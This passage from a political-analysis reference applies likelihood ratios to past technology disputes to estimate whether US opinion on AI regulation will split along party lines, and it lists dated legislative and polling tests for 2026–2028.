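| Lasting partisan gap | None in 2014 or 2016 | None known | None known | None by 2018; 17 points in 2022 |

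### Worked example: leaders on opposite sides

A likelihood ratio measures how much a signal should move a reader:

likelihood ratio = share of sorted issues that showed the signal ÷ share of unsorted issues that showed it

A ratio of 1 means that the signal is equally common in disputes that sorted along party lines and disputes that did not, so it does not help predict which group a new issue will join. Party leaders took opposite sides in all four disputes that sorted (climate change, nuclear power, stem cells and COVID-19). They also did so in one of the four that did not sort, while pollsters were still measuring opinion on it.

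1. Add one to each count and two to each total. The signal then appears in 5 of 6 sorted issues and 2 of 6 unsorted ones.
2. Divide the first share by the second: 83.3% ÷ 33.3% = 2.5.
3. Multiply the starting odds by the ratio. Even odds, 1 to 1, become 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 71%.

The additions in the first step are equivalent to adding two imaginary cases to each group, one with the signal and one without. Without them, a signal seen in every sorted issue and no unsorted one would have an infinite ratio, which would mean certainty from only a handful of cases.

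The same arithmetic applies when a signal is absent. Party leaders took opposite sides on every sorted issue, but did not on three of the unsorted ones. The adjusted counts of absences are 1 of 6 for sorted issues and 4 of 6 for unsorted ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which lowers a 50% probability of sorting to 20%. The absence of a split between leaders would therefore be more informative than a split, provided they had had time to take positions. They took weeks to divide over COVID-19 and two decades over nuclear power.

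The other signals are weaker:

| Signal | Sorted issues | Unsorted issues | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders on opposite sides | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2.5 | 71% |
| A party-line vote of any kind | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| A party-line floor vote on a bill or resolution itself | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Money on one side, for any purpose | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1.0 | 50% |

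Lowering the cut-off for votes from 90 to 60 doesn't help. Three of the four sorted issues then have a divided vote on a bill, with climate change and stem cells added, but so do two of the four unsorted issues, with GM food added. The ratio is 1.3.

The table omits news cues because nobody has counted them for the unsorted issues. If, among those issues, cues were heavy only for net neutrality, their ratio would also be 2.5. If any report of a divided vote counts as a cue, GM food had them too and the ratio falls to 1.7. The table also omits the partisan gap among voters because that gap was used to label the issues, so using it to predict the labels would be circular.

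### Why the ratios are fragile

With only eight cases, one doubtful classification can change the result. If the 2016 platform is enough to count GM food as an issue on which leaders took opposite sides, the ratio for that signal drops from 2.5 to 1.7, and a 50% probability rises to 63% instead of 71%. If the 17-point gap in 2022 is enough to count net neutrality as sorted, the signal appears in all five sorted issues and none of the three unsorted ones. The ratio then rises from 2.5 to 4.3, and a 50% probability rises to 81%.

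Timing is a bigger problem for votes. Only signals that come before voters divide can forecast the division, and in the sorted disputes every party-line vote came afterwards. Counting only earlier votes gives none of four sorted issues and one of four unsorted ones (net neutrality), a ratio of 0.5. This is a good reason not to treat votes as an early warning. Taken literally, the ratio would even make a party-line vote evidence that voters will not sort, but net neutrality alone is too little evidence for that conclusion.

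People also chose these cases knowing how they ended. Climate change is famous because opinion on it sorted by party, and net neutrality is interesting because officials split and voters mostly didn't. The sample leaves out the many technologies that alarmed some experts, produced a hearing or two and then dropped out of the news. Most of them probably showed no signals and no sorting, and including them would raise the ratios. For a fairer sample, researchers would start with every technology risk on which Congress held hearings between, say, 1970 and 2015, and date the signals before looking at any polls.

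I assumed even starting odds for convenience. If only one technology risk in ten ever sorts along party lines, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and disagreement between party leaders raises the probability from 10% to about 22%. A reader who thinks that most issues sort in today's Congress would start much higher. Old cases may also be a poor guide to the present, because the parties in Congress overlapped far more at the time of the ozone treaty, for example.

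Leaders on opposite sides (2.5), a party-line vote (1.5) and heavy news cues (2.5, on the generous count) are plainly not independent signals, so their ratios shouldn't be multiplied. A president takes a side, reporters cover it, and members of his party vote accordingly, so a single decision produces all three. Net neutrality had all three by 2011. Multiplying the ratios would give 9.4 and turn even odds into 90%, which overstates the evidence because it counts the same decision three times.

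### A reading rule

The following rule is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. The 10-point and 90-point thresholds come from the earlier cases and definitions. The other thresholds are judgements about what would be hard to reach by accident.

| Signal | Leads or lags voters | Threshold | What it does to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders on opposite sides | Leads | A president or nominee and the other party's platform or congressional leaders disagree about the same specific policy | Raises them to about 70%, once |
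| Party cues in the news | Leads | A cue gap of 50 points for a year, with the president's own cues left out | Nothing extra; shows that the disagreement is reaching voters |
| One-sided money | Unclear | 75% of spending in close general elections favours one party, in two election cycles | Nothing by itself |
| Votes in Congress or a state | Lags | A score of 90 on a separate bill that leaves state powers alone | Raises them to 60% at most, and not on top of the leaders' 70% |
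| Partisan gap | Decides | 10 points on the same question in two surveys in a row, in the direction that the leaders' positions point | Settles that sorting has begun |

Readers should apply the rule separately to loss of control, jobs, data centres, and the pace and regulation of development. If a president attacks opponents of data centres, only the estimate for data centres should change, because he has not taken a position on whether people can control advanced AI.

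The condition about direction guards against false alarms. The Republican lead in concern about AI from 2021 to 2023 would have counted as sorting under the 10-point threshold alone, even though leaders had not yet divided over AI.

A lasting gap between the parties shows that sorting has begun, but it can appear while the parties still mostly agree. In 2022, Democrats and Republicans differed by 17 points on net neutrality, yet a majority of each gave the same answer. Sorting has gone much further once most Democrats and most Republicans give opposite answers.

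### What would count against sorting

Some observations should lower the estimate, such as a chamber passing a frontier AI bill with the votes of most of its Republicans, especially if the White House objects. Support from a large minority of Republicans would not be enough, because more than a third of Republican senators supported stem cell research in 2006, after voters had split over it along party lines.

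If the gap between Republican and Democratic voters in general concern about AI stays under 10 points through 2028 while Trump and the Democrats keep arguing about regulation, AI will look more like net neutrality than like climate change. An experiment in which party labels barely change what people think of a safety rule would support the same conclusion.

The failure of a Republican's AI bill is weaker evidence for sorting than it may seem, because most AI bills fail. Broadband Breakfast cites a trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or 12%, became law. A bill that leaders stop after it clears a committee without dissent is stronger evidence than one that dies in committee, though the leaders may have other reasons.

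### Tests with dates

| When | Event | Towards sorting | Against sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | House vote on permits for projects on federal land, including data centres | Little either way | Little either way |
| By 3 January 2027, or later under a new number | Recorded House vote on the FRONTIER Act | Under a tenth of Republicans vote yes | Half or more of Republicans vote yes |
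| January to early March 2027 | Utah's legislative session | Republicans defeat a frontier AI bill on the floor with no push from Washington | Most Republicans vote for one |
| Mid-2027 and mid-2028 | Pew's question on concern about AI, if it keeps its schedule | A gap of +10 or more both times | A gap under +5 both times |
| 31 July 2027 | First half-yearly super PAC reports | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself |
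| Summer 2028 | Party platforms | Opposite positions on binding safety duties | Both parties support such duties |

The permitting bill is the first signal and the least useful. It passed the Senate 62–33 on 20 November 2026, and Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026) reports that 14 Democrats and one independent joined most Republicans. If Republicans still held 53 seats that day, the score was between 53 and 66. The House had started its debate but not voted by the afternoon of 1 December. The bill would speed up data centres, renewable energy, and oil and gas production, and many opponents object to its effect on tribal lands, so a Democrat could vote no without having any opinion on AI.

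The FRONTIER Act, which would impose safety duties on frontier developers, is a much better test if it reaches the floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in committee in its latest record, dated September. Jay Obernolte hoped for a vote in December, but if the bill is unfinished when this Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Republicans will hold about 173 seats in the new House, so a tenth of them would be about 17 members and half would be about 87.

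In Utah, Doug Fiefia told a panel on 1 December that he would bring back his frontier AI bill in the coming session. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia also wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and to leave issues such as children's safety and fraud to the states. If he drops the catastrophic risk provisions from the new bill, it may be because he expects Congress to handle those risks rather than because Republicans have turned against the provisions.

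Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues, so it is better to record the share of Republican legislators who vote for frontier AI bills than the number of new frontier AI laws.

Pew's survey is the most important test because it measures voters directly and has used the same question since 2021. The gap between the parties was +7 in 2026. With about 2,500 people from each party in each survey, chance alone can move the gap by about 4 points from one year to the next, so a rise to +10 in 2027 could easily be chance. A second reading of +10 or more in 2028 would be much harder to attribute to chance.

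The 2028 platforms will show whether the parties disagree about the danger or only about who should write the rules. The Republicans already promised in 2024 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so another promise to cut regulation would not be a new signal. It would be new information if one platform demanded mandatory safety tests for advanced AI and the other rejected them, or if both demanded that companies prove, before releasing a system, that people can control it.
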